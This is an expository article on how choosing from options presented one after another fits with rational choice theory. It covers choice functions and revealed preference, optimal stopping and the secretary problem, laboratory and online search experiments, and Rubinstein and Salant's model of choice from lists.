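# Choosing from options presented in sequence: theory, laboratory and field evidence, and what they imply for rational choice

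## What standard choice theory assumes about seeing the options

Choice theory, a part of economics shared with philosophy and psychology, describes how a person picks one option out of several. Its standard model assumes that the person can see all the options. Outside the model, options tend to turn up in some order, as with job offers over a few weeks, flats over a season of viewings, or products over many pages of search results. Presentation is sequential when people see options, or groups of options, one after another instead of all at once. Researchers study whether the order changes what people choose, and whether such a change is a mistake.

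Suppose an accountant is offered jobs by a bank, a hospital, a school and a theatre. In one case, all four offers arrive on the same Monday, and she has until Friday to answer. In another, one offer arrives each Monday for four weeks, and she must answer each by that Friday. The jobs and her tastes are the same in both cases. Standard choice theory describes the first case well, but it has no way to represent the sequence of offers in the second.

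### Menus, preferences and choice functions

Let X be the set of all the options she might face, here the four jobs. A menu is any non-empty subset of X, and represents the options available in one choice problem. A complete description of her behaviour is called a choice function, c, which gives the one member she would choose from every menu A, written c(A). Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) also introduce this idea with a job applicant in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*. Four jobs make fifteen menus. Four of these contain only one job, so the accountant has a real choice to make in the other eleven.

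A preference relation describes a person's attitude to the options, not her behaviour. It is complete, meaning that of any two jobs she likes one at least as much as the other. It is also transitive, meaning that if she likes the bank at least as much as the hospital, and the hospital at least as much as the school, she likes the bank at least as much as the school. The usual assumption of rationality connects her preferences to her behaviour. In Osborne and Rubinstein's version, a rational person has a preference relation, is aware of the set of possible alternatives whenever she has to choose, and picks the best of them according to that relation. Her tastes can be odd, so someone who always picks the most painful option can still be rational. She also doesn't have to consult a ranking consciously. If some ranking reproduces all her choices, economists call her choice function rationalisable.

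Few choice functions fit a ranking of the options. With three options, only six of the 24 possible functions do, and with the accountant's four jobs, only 24 of 20,736 do.

### Two tests of consistency

Nobody can observe a ranking directly, so economists want to test for one using choices alone. For choice functions, the test is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing options a person would not have chosen leaves her choice unchanged. Formally, if A is part of a larger menu B, and c(B) lies in A, then c(A) = c(B).

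Suppose the accountant takes the bank job whenever it is on offer, and takes the hospital job when the choice is between the hospital and the school. She passes the test. Now suppose she still takes the bank job from all three, but takes the hospital job when only the bank and the hospital are on offer. She fails, because removing the school job, which she would not have taken anyway, changes her choice.

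Anyone who chooses by a ranking satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the best option on a large menu is still the best on any smaller menu that contains it. Conversely, anyone who satisfies the condition chooses as if following a ranking. To prove this, let the accountant choose from all four jobs and call her pick a₁. Remove it, call her pick from the other three a₂, and continue until only a₄ is left. For any menu A, let aₘ be the earliest job in this sequence that A contains. Then A is contained in {aₘ, …, a₄}, from which she picked aₘ, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives she picks aₘ from A. The sequence is therefore a ranking that accounts for all eleven choices.

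The weak axiom of revealed preference extends the test to ties. It uses a choice correspondence, which assigns to each menu A the set C(A) of options a person might choose. Under the axiom, if she might choose a when b is available, then she might choose b from another menu containing a only if she might also choose a there. An accountant who would take either the hospital or the school, and who prefers both to the bank, satisfies the axiom. She would violate it if she would take either job when only the hospital and the school had made offers, but only the hospital job once the bank had made one too, because adding an offer she does not want would change her choice between the other two. When she has exactly one possible choice from every menu, the weak axiom is equivalent to independence of irrelevant alternatives.

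People fail these tests even when they can see all the options at once. Osborne and Rubinstein asked about 1,300 people online to choose between camera A, which had the better rating, and camera B, which had more megapixels, and 52% chose B. When the options included a third camera that was worse than B on both rating and megapixels, B's share rose to 68%.

Choices that fit no single ranking can still be sensible. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, retold by Osborne and Rubinstein, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon over steak. When the waiter adds that there are also snails and frog's legs, the diner, who detests both, switches to steak. He infers from the extra dishes that the kitchen is good, and so expects a better steak. A ranking fits his choices again if the modeller treats good steak and bad steak as separate options. The modeller can likewise separate options by quality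 when choosers infer something about an option's quality from its place in a sequence.

Sequence first matters to the standard theory when independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, as Rubinstein and Salant (2008) point out in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*. The accountant described earlier takes the bank job when she has all three offers, but the hospital job when she has only those two. If the school requires an early answer and she turns it down, she then chooses between the bank and the hospital, and takes the hospital. She can no longer end up at the bank, the job she would have taken had she answered all three letters together.

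### A set has no order

A choice function takes sets as its input, and {bank, hospital} and {hospital, bank} are the same set, so the function cannot give the bank for one and the hospital for the other. Suppose the accountant takes whichever of these two jobs she hears about first. To record this, an economist would have to write both c({bank, hospital}) = bank and c({bank, hospital}) = hospital, and then c would no longer be a function. The irrelevance of order is therefore built into the notation, and is not a prediction that evidence could contradict.

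A choice correspondence can represent both observations as C({bank, hospital}) = {bank, hospital}, but this also represents someone who does not care which job she gets. Rubinstein and Salant interpret C(A) as the set of options that a person chooses from A under some circumstances outside the model, and order of arrival can be one of these circumstances.

To express the claim that order matters, the theory needs a richer input than a set of options. *A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) replaces the set with a list, which is a menu together with the order in which the chooser meets its options. Order invariance, the condition that she makes the same choice however the list is shuffled, can then be true or false of a given chooser. *(A, f)* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) pairs the menu A with a "frame" f, an observable circumstance that is irrelevant to a rational assessment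 of the options but still affects the choice. An ordering or a default option can be a frame.

Oliva and Zahn (2018), in *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures*, distinguish a budget, which restricts *what* a person can choose, from the layout of a shop or website, which restricts *how* she can choose. If she sees a whole list at once, she can jump to the middle or split it at a price she is willing to pay. If she has to open the list item by item, she can only take the current item or move on. Rubinstein and Salant's model represents both cases as the same list.

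### Where sequential presentation puts the pressure

Rubinstein and Salant's 2008 chapter breaks the standard approach into three assumptions. First, the chooser objectively identifies the set of objects in front of her. Second, her choices are consistent with maximising some preference relation, which they call her behavioural preferences. Third, these are identical to her mental preferences, the ones in her head.

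However options are presented, a person's choices may not reveal what they prefer. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who has a clear idea of what makes him happy but, through some fault in his "operating system", consistently does the opposite. His choices fit a ranking, but it is the reverse of his own. Osborne and Rubinstein give a more plausible example, in which the mismatch comes from the order of the options. An employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first whose quality is at least 0, or the last one if nobody reaches it. This is satisficing, taking the first option that is good enough. Let candidates a, b, c and d have qualities −1, −2, 1 and 3. As long as the alphabetical order stays fixed, her choices pass every test above, and the ranking that fits them puts c first, then d, b and a. Yet she rates d well above c, which ranks higher only because it comes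 earlier in the alphabet.

Sequential presentation challenges a more basic assumption, that the chooser can identify the set of options. On the first Monday of the four-week version, the accountant has one letter, from the bank. She can accept that job or turn it down and see what else comes, and the value of waiting depends on what she expects. Suppose she accepts, and three weeks later the theatre offers her a job she would have loved. An observer who writes up the case after a month will say that she chose from a menu of four jobs, and will infer that she prefers the bank to the theatre. She has no such preference and has done nothing inconsistent, because she never had that menu. The observer therefore has to establish what she was choosing from before calling her inconsistent.

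In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon observed that most models of rational choice assume that people evaluate all alternatives before choosing, whereas people often examine them one at a time. *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (2026) still describes revealed preference theory as assuming that people choose after thoroughly considering every alternative.

### How sequential presentations differ

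Simon gave the example of a man selling his house, who has to accept or refuse each offer before he hears the next. He noted that offers might also come in batches of two or more, with the seller deciding on the best of each batch. Job seekers face both patterns. Guo (2020) reports in *The Cyclicality of Job Creation with Multiple Offers* that around a third of people hired while not employed had chosen their job over another available at the same time. For the rest, the assumption that all offers are available at once is an idealisation.

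Presentations also differ in whether they allow recall, which means going back to an option one has passed over. Models of job search commonly rule it out, while models of shopping usually allow it freely. Some evidence supports allowing it in shopping. Armstrong (2016), in *Ordered Consumer Search*, cites data on online book buyers in which about 40% of those who looked at several sellers went back to buy from an earlier one. Recall can also be attempted but fail. The astronomer Johannes Kepler, looking for a second wife after 1611, interviewed eleven candidates. On his friends' advice, he proposed to the fourth after he had met the fifth, but she turned him down and he married the fifth. Petruccelli (1982), in *Full-Information Best-Choice Problems with Recall of Observations and Uncertainty of Selection*, models this situation, with a chance of success that may depend on how long ago the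 option appeared. Sometimes the party making the offer decides whether to allow recall. Akin and Platt study sellers who can make either recallable offers or "exploding" ones, which the buyer must take at once or lose.

A chooser may or may not know how many options are still to come and how good they are likely to be. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989), the source of the Kepler story, is a history of the best-known mathematical puzzle in this area. In its basic form, an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order, can compare each only with those already seen, cannot return to an applicant once rejected, and succeeds only by hiring the best. Ferguson remarks that at least one author has modified each of these conditions. In some versions the number of applicants is random. In others the employer knows the distribution of applicants' quality, and so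 can learn a good deal from a single interview about whether to wait.

It also matters who sets the order. In the secretary problem, chance does. Armstrong's shoppers often choose it themselves; for example, among book buyers who looked at two sellers, 57% started with Amazon. A travel website may rank hotels for its customers, and sellers may pay for a place at the top of the search results. If the ranking is useful, or if the most suitable seller also bids the most, a sensible buyer starts at the top. The order then affects her choice because it gives her information, and Salant and Rubinstein warn against calling such information a frame.

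### A list in view, options revealed one by one, and a menu partly unseen

Writers on order effects often fail to distinguish three situations that differ in what the chooser can see. In one, all four letters lie on the accountant's desk and she reads them from the top of the pile. She knows that the menu consists of the four jobs. If she reads every letter and their order carries no information about the jobs, but shuffling the pile still changes her decision, then her choices are inconsistent in the sense that the standard theory rules out.

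When the letters come a week apart, we should expect many reasonable people to choose differently than if the letters had all arrived on one Monday, because someone who has heard only from the bank cannot yet compare its offer with the theatre's.

In the remaining situation, she never sees part of the menu. The theatre's letter may have gone to her spam folder, or she may be too busy to open more than two letters. Simon used one symbol for the full set of options and another for those a person actually considers, which later writers call the consideration set. Caplin, Dean and Martin start *Search and Satisficing* from the observation that people make many everyday decisions without examining every option and so may miss the best one. Which options they examine can depend heavily on the order. For their paper on choice from lists, Rubinstein and Salant asked 131 students to imagine editing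 a law journal, with seven arbitrarily numbered papers to choose from and time to read three. Of these students, 79% put paper 1 on their reading list and 14% included paper 5.

A person with fixed tastes can look inconsistent if she sees only part of the menu, as in this example adapted from Salant and Rubinstein. The accountant likes the school job best, then the bank, then the hospital. The letters lie in the order hospital, bank, school, and she opens only the first two. When all three letters are there, she takes the bank job, the better of the two she has read about. If the hospital's letter is removed, she opens the letters from the bank and the school and takes the school job. Her choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, even though her ranking did not change and she took the best job she knew of both times.

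Oliva and Zahn describe someone shopping online for a hard drive, with ten results to a page. The first ten drives appear together in a list, but the shopper must click through to the next page to see the eleventh, and most shoppers leave some pages unopened. If the shopper buys the third drive on the first page, a retailer who knows only which drives were in stock and which one sold cannot tell whether the shopper preferred it to every other drive or only to the two above it.

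## How a rational chooser handles options that arrive one at a time, and how people compare

An accountant whose job offers arrive a week apart faces an optimal stopping problem. The best rule is usually to accept the first offer that meets a threshold, which can change as fewer options remain. Even if she follows the best rule and makes no mistake, the job she ends up with can depend on the order in which the offers arrive.

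### Four offers with no recall

Suppose that each offer is worth a number between 0 and 1 to the accountant, with every value equally likely and each offer independent of the others. She knows this and knows that there will be exactly four offers. She cannot go back to an offer she has turned down, and she wants the highest value she can get on average. She can find her best rule by working backwards from the last week, a method called backward induction.

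If she gets as far as the fourth offer she takes it, because the alternative is no job. On average it is worth 0.5, so in the third week she should accept anything worth at least 0.5. For the earlier weeks, let v be the value of waiting. A new offer falls short of v with probability v, in which case she waits and has v. With probability 1 − v it beats v, and is then worth (1 + v)/2 on average. The prospect of an offer that she is free to refuse is therefore worth

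v × v + (1 − v) × (1 + v)/2 = (1 + v²)/2.

Setting v = 0.5 gives 0.625, which is what she can expect if she turns down the second offer, so it is her threshold in the second week. Setting v = 0.625 gives 0.695, her threshold in the first week. Setting v = 0.695 gives 0.742, the expected value of the whole search before it begins. Her thresholds from the first week to the fourth are therefore 0.695, 0.625, 0.5 and 0.

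Suppose the four offers are worth 0.66, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If they arrive in the order 0.66, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, she turns down 0.66 because it is below 0.695, turns down 0.2, and accepts 0.6. If the order is 0.2, 0.66, 0.6, 0.1, she accepts 0.66 in the second week. The menu, her tastes and her rule are the same in both cases. Of the 24 possible orders, 16 lead her to the best job, six to the job worth 0.6, one to the job worth 0.2 and one to the job worth 0.1, so an observer who knew only the menu and her choice would occasionally conclude that she likes the worst job best.

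Her rule also produces a position effect. Before any offer arrives, she has a 30% chance of ending up with the first, 26% with the second, and 22% with each of the others, even though nothing about the early jobs makes them better. So if people take early options more often than late ones, that alone is not evidence of a bias.

The ban on recall causes this result. If the accountant could go back to any earlier offer without penalty, she would wait four weeks and take the best one, the 0.66 job, whatever the order. Across all possible sets of offers, she would average 0.8 instead of 0.742.

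### Recall with a cost for each look

Suppose instead that she can always go back, but has to pay a fixed cost c to see each new option. Let z be the value of the best option so far. The next option beats it with probability 1 − z, and then by (1 − z)/2 on average, so one more look brings an expected gain of (1 − z)²/2. She should keep looking while this exceeds c. Her threshold is the z that solves

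(1 − z)²/2 = c.

The threshold is 0.9 if looking costs 0.005, 0.8 if it costs 0.02, and 0.6 if it costs 0.08.

This threshold does not fall as the search goes on, because she cannot recover what she has already paid and her next look has the same cost and the same odds as her last. Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues (2001), in *Consumer Search*, describe the equivalent rule for a shopper looking for a low price among an unlimited number of sellers. She sets one critical price and buys from the first seller who charges less. If the list of options is finite, she goes back to an earlier one only after reaching the end.

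Order still matters in this problem, but on different menus. When looking at an option costs 0.02, she stops at the first option worth at least 0.8. Nothing on the menu of 0.66, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 is worth that much, so she looks at all four and takes 0.66, whatever their order. On a menu containing both 0.85 and 0.95, she takes whichever she meets first. To an onlooker she seems to be satisficing, but she has worked out what counts as good enough from the cost of looking. Biologists reason in a similar way about whether an animal should eat the prey it has just met or move on.

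Without a search cost, a rational chooser would look at every option and choose the best. She has to know how the options' values are distributed to work out what another look is worth.

### When the chooser sees only ranks

The employer in the secretary problem sees only the applicants' ranks, so she cannot set thresholds like these. She aims to hire the best applicant overall.

With four applicants, an employer's best rule for hiring the best one is to pass over the first and then hire the next one who beats everyone so far. This rule fails if the best applicant comes first and succeeds in all six possible orders if the best comes second. If the best comes third, the rule succeeds only when the better of the first two came first, which happens in three of the six orders. If the best comes fourth, it succeeds only when the best of the other three came first, which happens in two of the six.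 The rule therefore succeeds in 11 of the 24 possible orders, or 46%. Hiring the first applicant would succeed in six, and passing over the first two would succeed in ten.

Sánchez Galán (2026), in *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e*, explains why the best rule has this form. If the applicant in position i out of n is the best so far, the probability that she is the best of all is i/n, which rises as the interviews go on. The chance of succeeding by carrying on falls. At some point it becomes right to hire the next applicant who is the best so far. An employer who passes over r applicants succeeds with probability

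(r/n) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)).

If x is the fraction r/n, this probability approaches x ln(1/x) as n grows. It is highest when x = 1/e, or about 37%, where e is the base of natural logarithms, and the probability of success is also 1/e at that point. Sánchez Galán proved that certain close approximations to 1/e, such as 3/8, 4/11 and 7/19, also give the exact cutoff for short lists. With eight applicants, for example, the employer should pass over the first three.

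The 37% rule applies only when the chooser sees just the options' ranks. *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem* (Goldstein, Suri and colleagues, 2017) calculates how often the best possible player would find the highest of several values, first when the player sees only ranks and then when the player sees the values and knows their distribution.

| Number of options | Ranks only | Values seen, distribution known |
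|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.8% | 65.5% |
| 7 | 41.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 39.9% | 60.9% |
| 15 | 38.9% | 59.9% |

The success rate is also low because only hiring the best applicant counts as a success. *The satisficing secretary problem* (Brera and Fu, 2023) counts hiring either of the top two. With 100 applicants, an employer can pass over the first 39, then hire the first applicant who is better than everyone before. From the 70th applicant onwards, she also accepts anyone who is second best so far. She succeeds 58% of the time, compared with about 37% in the standard problem.

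Changing the goal can change the right decision even when everything else stays the same. Suppose the accountant sees values, knows their distribution, and gains only if she gets the best of the four offers. Her thresholds are then 0.776, 0.690, 0.5 and 0, and she should never take an offer worse than one she has already seen, unless she is forced to at the end. She would turn down the 0.66 job in both of the orders above. Judging whether someone stopped too early therefore requires knowing what they could see, what they knew about the options to come, and what they stood to gain.

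### Experiments that show only ranks

In *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, Seale and Rapoport (1997) gave participants only the information that the secretary problem assumes: each applicant's rank among those seen so far, with the ranks updated after every interview. The 37% rule is therefore a fair benchmark for their choices. Participants behaved much as the rule recommends, passing over some applicants to set a standard and then taking one who beat it, but they usually started accepting too early and did not improve with practice.

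Zwick and colleagues added costs and recall. They asked 97 business students in Hong Kong to search for a flat 100 times each, from a list of 20 or 60. The students saw only ranks. They could rent the current flat, visit the next, or try to go back to an earlier one, which was still available with probability 0.9 after one visit, 0.81 after two, and so on. They earned ten Hong Kong dollars for renting the best flat on the list and nothing for any other. Some students had to pay for each visit.

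The best policy is to view flats without choosing one until a certain visit, and then to try for the best flat so far, even if that means calling back an earlier one. The table compares that visit with the average visit at which students first accepted a flat that was the best so far or tried to call back an earlier one.

| List and cost per visit | Best time to act | Students accepted | Students called back | Earnings lost |
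|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 flats, free | 15 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 16% |
| 20 flats, $0.30 | 6 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 41% |
| 60 flats, free | 32 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 21% |
| 60 flats, $0.10 | 13 | 17.8 | 21.2 | over 100% |

The students searched too little when visits were free. When visits cost money, they reacted to the cost, but not nearly enough, so they searched too much, and those with the long list lost money on average.

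The benchmark suits this experiment well because the students knew the length of the list, the cost, the prize and the odds of getting a flat back, and the order was random. In the free conditions, attitudes to risk cannot explain the results, because each round had only two outcomes, ten dollars or nothing. Cautious and bold students alike do best by making the ten dollars as likely as possible.

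### Experiments that show values

Goldstein and colleagues put the secretary problem online as a game. An "evil dictator" presents the player with 7 or 15 boxes of money and will spare her only if she stops at the one with the most money. In total, 6,537 people played 48,336 games. They saw the amount in each box they opened but were told nothing about the distribution of amounts, which stayed the same from game to game for each player. After each game, they saw the contents of every box.

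The benchmark for good play rises with experience. In her first game, a player doesn't know whether ten million dollars is a lot, so she must rely almost entirely on ranks and can hope to win at most about 41% of the time with 7 boxes or 39% with 15. After many games she knows the distribution and could win about 62% or 60% of the time. To see how fast anyone could make this transition, Goldstein and colleagues simulated a player with a perfect memory who starts with the right thresholds in percentile terms and only has to learn which amounts they correspond to. This simulated player matched the best rank-only player in its first game and reached the higher win rates within seven games.

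Players started well below the rank-only rate, reached it by about their second game, and kept improving. Over ten games their win rate rose by about 25 percentage points, to within about five points of the highest achievable rate. Judged against the 37% rule, experienced players would have looked better than optimal. Weak players dropping out does not fully explain the improvement, since those who played at least seven games also improved.

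The way players decided also changed. In first games, the best-fitting model had players stop at each box with a fixed probability if it was the best so far, whatever it contained. From the second game with 7 boxes, and the third with 15, a model with a separate threshold for each box fitted best. By the fourth game with 7 boxes, the range of plausible estimates for each threshold included the optimal value. Players also learned to open fewer boxes, by about a third of a box over five games, so stopping too early was not their main mistake.

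In *Learning To Stop Searching*, the journal version of the paper, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments that found no learning. In some of these, people saw only ranks, so they could not learn a distribution. In others, the experimenters had already told them the distribution. Small samples may also have hidden some learning. One earlier experiment had 12 to 14 people per condition and compared blocks of 40 games, whereas most of the learning online took place within the first ten games.

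In both versions of the dictator's game, the second-best option is worth nothing. Few real searches are like that, and in *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020) paid people according to the value of what they chose. In their main experiment, 129 people each bought a plane ticket 200 times. Each time, they saw up to ten prices one after another and could not go back to an earlier one. Prices followed a normal distribution with a mean of $180 and a standard deviation of $20. Participants first studied 50 sample prices and then drew a histogram for 100 more, with feedback, and most drew it accurately.

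The right comparison here is a rule like the accountant's, based on the expected value of waiting. A buyer following it accepts any price up to $180 at the ninth ticket, about $172 at the eighth and $167 at the seventh. The limit rises by a little over a dollar between the first ticket and the second, and by eight dollars between the eighth and the ninth. The rule fits the task closely but not perfectly, because participants earned points according to where their ticket's price fell between the cheapest and the most expensive of the ten in that sequence, not according to the price alone.

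People stopped at ticket 4.7 on average, compared with 5.2 under the optimal rule. The difference is small because two opposite errors partly offset each other. Early in the sequence, people accepted prices they should have refused, and from about the seventh ticket they refused prices they should have accepted. At the ninth ticket they accepted 28% of the time, compared with 50% under the optimal rule. They earned 6% less than they could have and did not improve over the 200 rounds.

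Baumann and colleagues explain both errors with a threshold that rises by the same number of dollars at each ticket. This threshold is too high at the start and too low near the end, when the optimal threshold climbs steeply. Their model uses only a starting point, a slope and a measure of how erratically the person decides, but it described people's choices almost as well as a model with a separate threshold for each position. A model that added a bias to the optimal thresholds did worse, and the data clearly conflicted with it for 35% of participants.

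The straight-line model also predicts that people will search longer where bargains are rare, whereas an optimal shopper would search longer where they are common, because waiting is likely to turn up a low price. Baumann and colleagues tested this prediction on 272 new participants, some of whom saw prices with many bargains and others prices with few. As the model predicted, participants stopped too soon where bargains were common and searched too long where they were rare. In a third experiment, with 95 people and realistic prices for 60 products sold on Amazon, buyers again accepted too readily at first and too reluctantly later.

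Manhardt and Duane (2026), in *Digital Nudge Effects in Optimal Stopping Games*, also showed people values, but judged their choices by a rule meant for people who see only ranks. Their 181 unpaid participants, aged 18 to 25, opened up to ten boxes in search of the largest amount and could not return to an earlier one. About 41% stopped within the first three boxes, and 50% stopped at box 6, 9 or 10. Only 3.3% stopped in the range they call "optimal", which comes from the secretary problem.

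That last figure is a poor measure of how well people chose. With ten options, the rank-only rule is to pass over three and then take the next one that beats all three, so the stopping point varies from game to game. If the boxes come in random order, someone who follows the rule perfectly stops at box 4 in only a quarter of games, and at box 6, 9 or 10 in almost half. Because the participants could see dollar amounts, stopping in the first three boxes could also be sensible. The best rule for a player who knows the distribution stops there in about a quarter of games. The 41% of participants who stopped that early may include many who stopped too soon, but they played only once and had no chance to learn the distribution, so this rule is also too demanding a standard.

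The experiment is more informative about its nudges, small changes to the screen meant to influence people without removing any options. One was a counter of the boxes opened so far. Manhardt and Duane expected it to make people stop sooner by reminding them of what they had given up, but people who saw it stopped about 1.3 boxes later on average. Such an effect would be hard to justify as rational, because people already knew there were ten boxes and the counter gave them no useful information about the amounts still to come. The evidence for it is modest, however: in the regression that allowed for every combination of nudges, the counter alone had an estimated effect of 0.6 boxes, with a standard error of 1.0.

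### Why people stop too early, and sometimes too late

Searching takes time and effort, and experimenters rarely measure either. Suppose the worry and preparation for each further offer take 0.02 off the accountant's payoff. Without recall, her first threshold drops from 0.695 to 0.657, so she takes the 0.66 job on the first Monday. An observer who didn't know about the worry and preparation would say she had stopped too early. Unmeasured effort of this sort could explain why Zwick's students searched too little when visits were free.

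Hidden costs cannot explain why other students searched too much when visits cost money, because a hidden cost on top of the stated one should have made them stop even sooner. They also cannot explain why Baumann's shoppers became too choosy near the end, because a hidden cost lowers a person's standards at every position.

Impatience has the same problem as an explanation. In real life, someone who needs a salary now has good reason to take a worse job sooner. In these experiments, stopping a round early did not make the payment for that round come sooner, though it did help to finish the session. An impatient participant would therefore behave much like one who finds searching tiresome, and would be less demanding throughout.

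Risk aversion may also explain why people search too little when their pay depends on the value of the option they choose, since a risk-averse person will settle for a decent offer rather than gamble on a better one. *A Hierarchical Cognitive Threshold Model of Human Decision Making* links individuals' departures from the optimal thresholds to their propensity for risk. But Zwick and colleagues cite experiments by Kogut and by Sonnemans in which risk aversion did not explain why people searched too little.

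Wrong beliefs about the distribution clearly matter for beginners, since players of the dictator's game improved as they learned what the boxes tended to contain. Yet Baumann's shoppers had learned the distribution before they started and still made systematic errors. They may have known how prices were spread but been unable to judge how good the best of the next three prices was likely to be, which is harder.

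People can also hold wrong beliefs about the sequence. Zwick's students were more willing to accept a flat that was the best so far if a long time had passed since the last such flat. When there were 20 flats in the sequence, they were less willing if they had already seen many best-so-far flats. In a random order, neither pattern helps predict what is still to come. The students seem to have expected more good flats after seeing many, and fewer after a long gap.

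A threshold that changes by the same amount with each new option explains more of the evidence than any of these, because it predicts both errors and when each will be larger. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* includes a rival model based on regret, in which people accept an option only if it beats both the optimal threshold and the best option they have passed up. Such regret could make people too strict late in a sequence, but never too lenient at the start.

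The straight line still describes behaviour more than it explains it, and it is unclear how widely it applies. Players of the dictator's game, studied by Goldstein and colleagues, came close to the optimal thresholds, which do not lie on a straight line. The two results may be compatible, because Goldstein and colleagues did not test a straight-line model and their players had a different goal.

People may keep using simple rules partly because they lose so little by them. Seong (2025), in *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem*, simulated eight rank-only rules. With 100 applicants and uniformly distributed values, a rule that stopped at the 70th applicant on average found the best one 36.8% of the time, and a rule that stopped at about the 79th did so 36.5% of the time, a difference too small to notice from experience. Errors can matter more, however. On Zwick's list of 20 flats,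 starting to choose six visits too early cost 21% of the achievable earnings when visits were free and 78% when they were not. Starting four visits too late cost 5% and 29%, respectively. Even where mistakes cost this much, the students' timing did not change significantly between their first 50 rounds and their last 50.

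## Choice from lists: when order only breaks ties, and when it does more

The accountant's thresholds depended on the cost of waiting and on what she knew about later offers. Rubinstein and Salant leave costs, beliefs and time out of their model of choice from lists. They start from what a person would choose from every possible list, and ask how much those choices can depend on order and still come from a preference.

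Let X again be the set of all options, which must be finite here. A choice function from lists, D, picks one option D(L) from every list L, and no option appears twice on a list. The accountant's four jobs make fifteen menus but 64 lists, because each menu of two jobs can be ordered in two ways, each menu of three in six, and the full menu in 24.

### Two conditions that amount to the same thing

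Suppose the accountant has a pile of four letters. She reads the top two on Monday evening and picks one, does the same with the bottom two on Tuesday, and on Wednesday chooses between the two winners, keeping them in their original order. Under partition independence, she ends up with the job she would have chosen after reading the whole pile in one go, and this holds wherever she splits the pile. In symbols, if L₁L₂ is the list L₁ followed by the list L₂, then

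D(L₁L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)).

Rubinstein and Salant also consider a deletion condition, which adapts independence of irrelevant alternatives to lists. Under this condition, if the accountant removes a letter she would not have chosen and leaves the others in order, her choice stays the same.

These conditions are equivalent. Suppose the deletion condition holds and the choice from L₁L₂ is an option a in L₂. Then a is still the choice after deleting all of L₁, and also after deleting everything except a and the winner of L₁. Splitting the list therefore also leads to a. The same argument works if a lies in L₁.

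Now assume partition independence, and let a be the choice from a list in which some other option x comes later. Write the list as L₁xL₂, with a in L₁. Split it just before x. The final choice is a, which is not in the second part, so a must have won the first part, and D(L₁) = a. Next, split the list just after x. The final choice is again a, so a beats the winner of L₂ when the two meet in that order, and D(a, D(L₂)) = a. If we now delete x, partition independence gives

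D(L₁L₂) = D(D(L₁), D(L₂)) = D(a, D(L₂)) = a.

If x is last on the list, D(L₁) = a completes the proof. A symmetric argument applies if x comes before a.

### Order as a tie-breaker

Rubinstein and Salant's main theorem is that a person satisfies both conditions if and only if she chooses as if she had a ranking that allows ties, with each group of tied options labelled "first" or "last". She takes the best option on any list, and if several tie for best, she takes the first or the last of them, depending on the group's label.

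An employer fits this description if she grades every candidate, hires the one with the highest grade, and, when there is a tie, always favours whoever applied first or always favours whoever she interviewed last. She does not fit it if she picks the middle of three tied candidates, or if she picks the earliest tied candidate on short lists and the latest on long ones.

The proof builds the ranking from lists of two options. Any two options a and b can be listed in two orders, so there are four possible patterns of choice.

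| Choice from (a, b) | Choice from (b, a) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| a | a | a is better |
| b | b | b is better |
| a | b | a tie, and the first wins |
| b | a | a tie, and the last wins |

We can then use lists of three to show that these comparisons form a ranking. Suppose a is better than b, and b is better than c. Split (a, b, c) after a. The choice from (b, c) is b, and the choice from (a, b) is a, so the choice from the whole list is a. Deleting b leaves a as the choice from (a, c). A similar argument starting from (c, b, a) shows that a is also the choice from (c, a), so a is better than c. Similar steps show that if a ties with b, and b ties in the same way with c, then a ties with c in that way too, and that anything better or worse than one member of a tied pair is also better or worse, respectively, than the other.

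A tied group cannot contain both ties that the first option wins and ties that the last option wins. Suppose the first option wins ties between a and b, and the last wins ties between b and c. Every possible relation between a and c then contradicts one of these assumptions. If a were better than c, a would also be better than b, and if c were better than a, c would also be better than b. If the first option won ties between a and c, it would also win ties between b and c. If the last option won them, it would also win ties between a and b.

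The same rule holds for longer lists. Suppose the accountant picks a from a long list. If we delete everything except a and one other option b, she still picks a, so a is at least as good as b. If the two tie, a comes before b when their group's label is "first" and after b when it is "last". This holds for every other option b on the list, which proves the theorem.

The theorem limits the effect of order for anyone who satisfies partition independence. If she never treats two options as tied, order has no effect on her choice. If shuffling a list does change her choice, she switches only between options that she also treats as equals in her other choices.

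Rubinstein and Salant extend the theorem to lists that repeat options, such as a run of advertisements, but the two conditions are then no longer equivalent. Suppose someone picks whichever product she sees advertised most often. After an extra advertisement for b, she either keeps her old choice or switches to b, so she satisfies the natural version of the deletion condition. But she violates the other condition. From (a, a, b, b, b, a, a, c, c, c) she picks a, which appears four times, but if she splits the list in the middle and chooses from each half, she picks b and then c, which eliminates a.

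### Satisficing

Rubinstein and Salant formalise satisficing with a strict ranking and a threshold option. The satisficer chooses the first option on the list that is at least as good as the threshold option, or the last option if none is. *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024) applies the same rule to a population whose members agree on what each option is worth but differ in their thresholds and the order in which they consider the options.

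This rule satisfies partition independence. Suppose the accountant considers the bank and the hospital good enough, but not the school or the theatre. From the list (school, hospital, theatre, bank) she takes the hospital job, and from (school, theatre) she takes the theatre job. In the theorem's terms, the bank and the hospital form the upper group, labelled "first", and the school and the theatre form the lower group, labelled "last".

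The ranking in the theorem may therefore differ from her own preferences. She may much prefer the bank to the hospital, but since both are good enough, she chooses as if they were equal. The same is true of the employer who interviewed in alphabetical order and seemed to prefer c to d. An observer who also saw her choose in other orders would find c and d tied, with a and b tied below them. He would no longer think she preferred c, but he still could not discover that she thought d much better.

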